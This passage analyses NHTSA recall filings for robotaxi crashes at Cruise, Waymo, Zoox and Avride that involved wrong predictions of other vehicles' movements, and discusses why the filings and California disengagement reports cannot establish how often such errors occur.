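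Cruise's filing doesn't include the distance at which the robotaxi braked or whether the Prius was slowing down, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. It also gives no reason why the robotaxi began its turn with a car approaching at that speed.

Cruise also gave two accounts of how the Prius moved. It told NHTSA that the car "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane" and went straight through the junction, but it told California that the Prius entered the junction "traveling straight from the turn lane instead of turning". In the first account, the software mistook a lane change for a turn, which would make this the only one of these crashes to involve that confusion. In the second, the Prius never changed direction, so its path class was "straight" throughout. The second account also weakens Cruise's defence, which depends on a sudden, unforeseeable change of direction.

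The figure of one incident in 123,560 turns is uncertain because it rests on a single event. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. Even if the figure is exact, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each made ten such turns a day would have a crash like this about every 12 days. The figure also does not measure how often the prediction was wrong, because most of those turns probably involved no speeding car in the opposite turn lane and so did not test it.

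After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area they served. On 6 July it released new software that, among other changes, improved prediction in similar conditions. Cruise determined that with this version the car would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but it did not publish the analysis. The fleet would have needed to make about 370,000 more unprotected left turns without a similar crash to show on the road, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen below one crash in 123,560 turns.

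The filing doesn't mention any injuries, but Cruise's report to California states that occupants of both cars were treated for minor ones. San Francisco police told The Drive (2022) that the robotaxi had three passengers and the Prius two occupants.

### Cruise, March 2023: a bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, another driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, one with two sections joined by a flexible connection, in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out of a stop into the lane ahead. The car's sensors detected both sections at first. Then the rear section hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down.

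According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The robotaxi therefore began braking too late. In label terms, the software predicted "keep" for a vehicle that was decelerating.

The rear section was in full view and slowing. If it slowed at 2 m/s² while the front section held a steady speed, the two would be 4 metres further apart after two seconds, which the connection between them doesn't allow. A check that the two sections stayed together would have exposed the mistake. The Bayesian filter described earlier would fail in the same way if it kept predicting the movement of a partly hidden vehicle and ignored measurements of the part still in view.

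Cruise's blog post about the crash, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and gave the impact speed as about 10 mph. Neither detail is in the filing. At that impact speed, if the bus had stopped and the robotaxi was braking at 5 m/s², two more metres would have prevented the collision. If the robotaxi was travelling at 10 m/s before it braked, it would have gained that distance by braking about 0.2 seconds earlier.

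Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Its pre-release tests evidently either did not include a braking bus with its front section hidden or did not catch the error. Cruise updated all 300 affected cars within two days. It found no other collision with the same cause in over a million driverless miles, and in its simulations the error appeared to require an unusual combination of positions, speed and timing. Cruise acknowledged, however, that its cars encountered articulated buses every day.

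### Waymo, December 2023: two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a central turn lane. The pickup's front wheels were at the back and turned to one side, so the pickup travelled at an angle, partly in the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

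Both cars were empty, nobody was hurt, and the difference in speed was small each time. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's future motion. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces that prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

Neither document describes the motion the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction its body pointed, as vehicles normally do, and so leave the lane. If the pickup was moving at 10 m/s with its body at 15 degrees to the road, the software would have predicted a sideways movement of 2.6 metres in the next second, when the pickup would not move sideways at all. The same error would have recurred every second. The pickup's recorded motion would have been straight along the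 road, so if this explanation is right, even a formula that simply continued that motion would have been more accurate.

Every car in Waymo's fleet ran software with the same weakness, so one vehicle towed this way could cause the same crash repeatedly, although the towing arrangement is probably exceptionally rare, as Waymo said. The two collisions are closer to one piece of evidence than two, so a crash rate that treats them as independent would be misleading.

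Waymo began installing new software on 20 December and finished on 12 January, without interrupting its service. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before it filed.

### Zoox, April 2025: a car that stopped at the edge of the road

The Zoox filing mentioned earlier concerns a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when a car crept out of a driveway towards the lane in which an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving. The correct speed label for the car was "stop", but the software had predicted something closer to "keep", which Zoox calls an "inaccurately confident prediction".

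The public statement reprinted in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, describes how the robotaxi tried to avoid the car, which the filing leaves out. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car once it had moved on. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane to give way, so steering right took the robotaxi towards it. The robotaxi then braked hard, but too late to avoid contact.

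In the statement, the car was "quickly approaching" the lane, but in the filing it was creeping, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The difference matters because a fast approach would make the prediction much easier to excuse. No one else's account can resolve the difference. Police told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that no incident report was filed and that the two parties exchanged information (*Robotaxi crash in Las Vegas led to Zoox recall*, 2025).

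Zoox stopped all driverless operation after the crash. Two days later it concluded from simulations that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed service in areas with lower speeds. Braking distance may explain this limit. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 10 metres from 25 mph. At the lower speed, the software could make the same wrong prediction and the car would still have room to correct for it. Zoox did not specify in its filing whether the predictions were more accurate at low speeds or whether only the outcomes were better.

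A single crash can't establish that the software was overconfident in general, because even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong. To support the phrase "inaccurately confident", Zoox would have to compare the software's predicted probabilities with the outcomes for many cars emerging from driveways. It may have done so internally, but the filing contains no probabilities. By 17 April, Zoox had installed an update on all 270 affected vehicles, but it didn't specify in the filing whether the update changed the prediction, the planner's response to it, or both.

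### Avride, August 2026: a recall that blames the car's own moves

Avride operates automated cars with a human supervisor in the driver's seat, and has carried Uber passengers in Dallas since December 2025. It recalled software on 223 vehicles because the software could veer, merge or change lanes without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The report describes these as faults in the car's own manoeuvres and does not attribute them to a wrong prediction of what the other vehicle would do. It gives only a vague cause, "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the car may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

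Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14150* describes an Avride car that began moving into the left lane in slow traffic in Dallas while a pickup was driving alongside and mostly past it. The Avride software may have failed to detect the pickup, misjudged its speed, expected it to make room, or planned too small a margin. Only the second and third explanations involve a wrong prediction, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell them from the others because the car's movement could look the same in all four.

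Avride's remedy limits sideways manoeuvres and prevents lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. Identifying a conflict usually requires forecasting where the other vehicle will be, so prediction may have played a part even though Avride doesn't mention it.

NHTSA opened its investigation in May with an *ODI Resume* (2026) that listed 16 crashes, and the agency reviewed a video of each. Some videos showed Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles. Others showed them failing to slow for vehicles entering the lane ahead, or for slow and stopped vehicles. A wrong path label could cause a car to miss a vehicle cutting in. Avride's filing covers only the sideways manoeuvres, so it doesn't explain those other crashes. The filing also refers to 21 incidents cited by NHTSA, without explaining why the *ODI Resume* lists 16.

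### What the filings show about frequency

The filings show that wrong predictions of other vehicles have contributed to crashes at three companies, but they can't show how common such errors are. Engineers can also use the filings as test cases, because they identify what may have contributed to the errors: a lane marking, a hidden section of a bus, the angle of a towed vehicle, and a slow movement towards the road.

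| Crash | Vehicles recalled | Time until the whole fleet had new software | Time until the filing | What the "cause" field contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | 80 | 33 days | 87 days | Nothing |
| Cruise, March 2023 | 300 | 2 days | 11 days | Nothing |
| Waymo, December 2023 | 444 | 32 days | 67 days | Nothing |
| Zoox, April 2025 | 270 | 9 days | 23 days | The defect again, in shorter form |

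The number of vehicles in a recall does not measure how often the failure occurred. Each company estimated that 100 per cent of its recalled vehicles had the defect, meaning that they all ran the affected software, but most of them never encountered the situation that caused the crash. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need the number of times the fleet encountered a similar situation. None of the filings includes that number, although Cruise's count of left turns comes closest.

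Some wrong predictions also never lead to a filing. If a car slows down needlessly for half a second, or the other driver gets out of the way, there is usually no crash to investigate. After a crash, the company has to trace it to a prediction and decide that the fault is a safety defect. That decision can be disputed. Cruise described its 2022 filing as voluntary, and wrote in the attached *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it had agreed to file "in deference to the agency's position". Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that NHTSA believed the law required the filing. If companies differ in what they treat as a safety defect, one with more recalls may simply be more willing to file.

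The company also chooses how to explain the crash. It has the sensor recordings and the software's predictions, so it is best placed to find the cause, but it also has a reason to present the crash as a freak event. Cruise called its 2022 crash "singular" and "exceptional", and the contact named on the attachment was a communications manager. NHTSA can investigate independently and opened a special investigation of that crash, but such investigations are separate from the ones that determine whether vehicles need a recall (Insurance Journal, 2022).

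Sorting recalls by cause is difficult even when the company offers several explanations. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), on hard braking, mentions less precise sensor data on vehicles very close behind and mistaken responses to a risk ahead, but its cause field is blank. The recall could be counted under either prediction or perception. Other recalls clearly fall outside this section. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes a robotaxi that crossed partly into the opposing lane during a wide right turn, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones.

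A company's statement that it has fixed a fault needs checking too. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car set off again while a school bus was still displaying its stop signals. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this could happen if the car determined that it was in the bus's way. Waymo said the corrected software was fully installed by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining this remedy on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation date. The fault was not a wrong prediction of another vehicle's path, and it doesn't show that the fixes for the four crashes failed. But Cruise, Waymo and Zoox published no test results that would let anyone check whether those fixes worked.

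California's *disengagement reports* record occasions when a test car left automated mode, either because the system gave up control or because a person took over. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 6,584 reports from 2023 and attributed 1,926 of them, or 29 per cent, to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory plan. There were several hundred times as many of these disengagements as there were crashes in the four recall filings.

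This percentage is not a reliable error rate either. Companies write these reports too, mostly from templates, and Ward found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584. A company that uses the same sentence for hundreds of disengagements can change the total a great deal. Cautious test drivers also take over more often than relaxed ones, and many takeovers may have prevented nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre. The reports do suggest that wrong predictions are far more common than recalls, but to calculate a usable rate, companies would have to compare every prediction with what the other vehicle did, whether or not anyone intervened.
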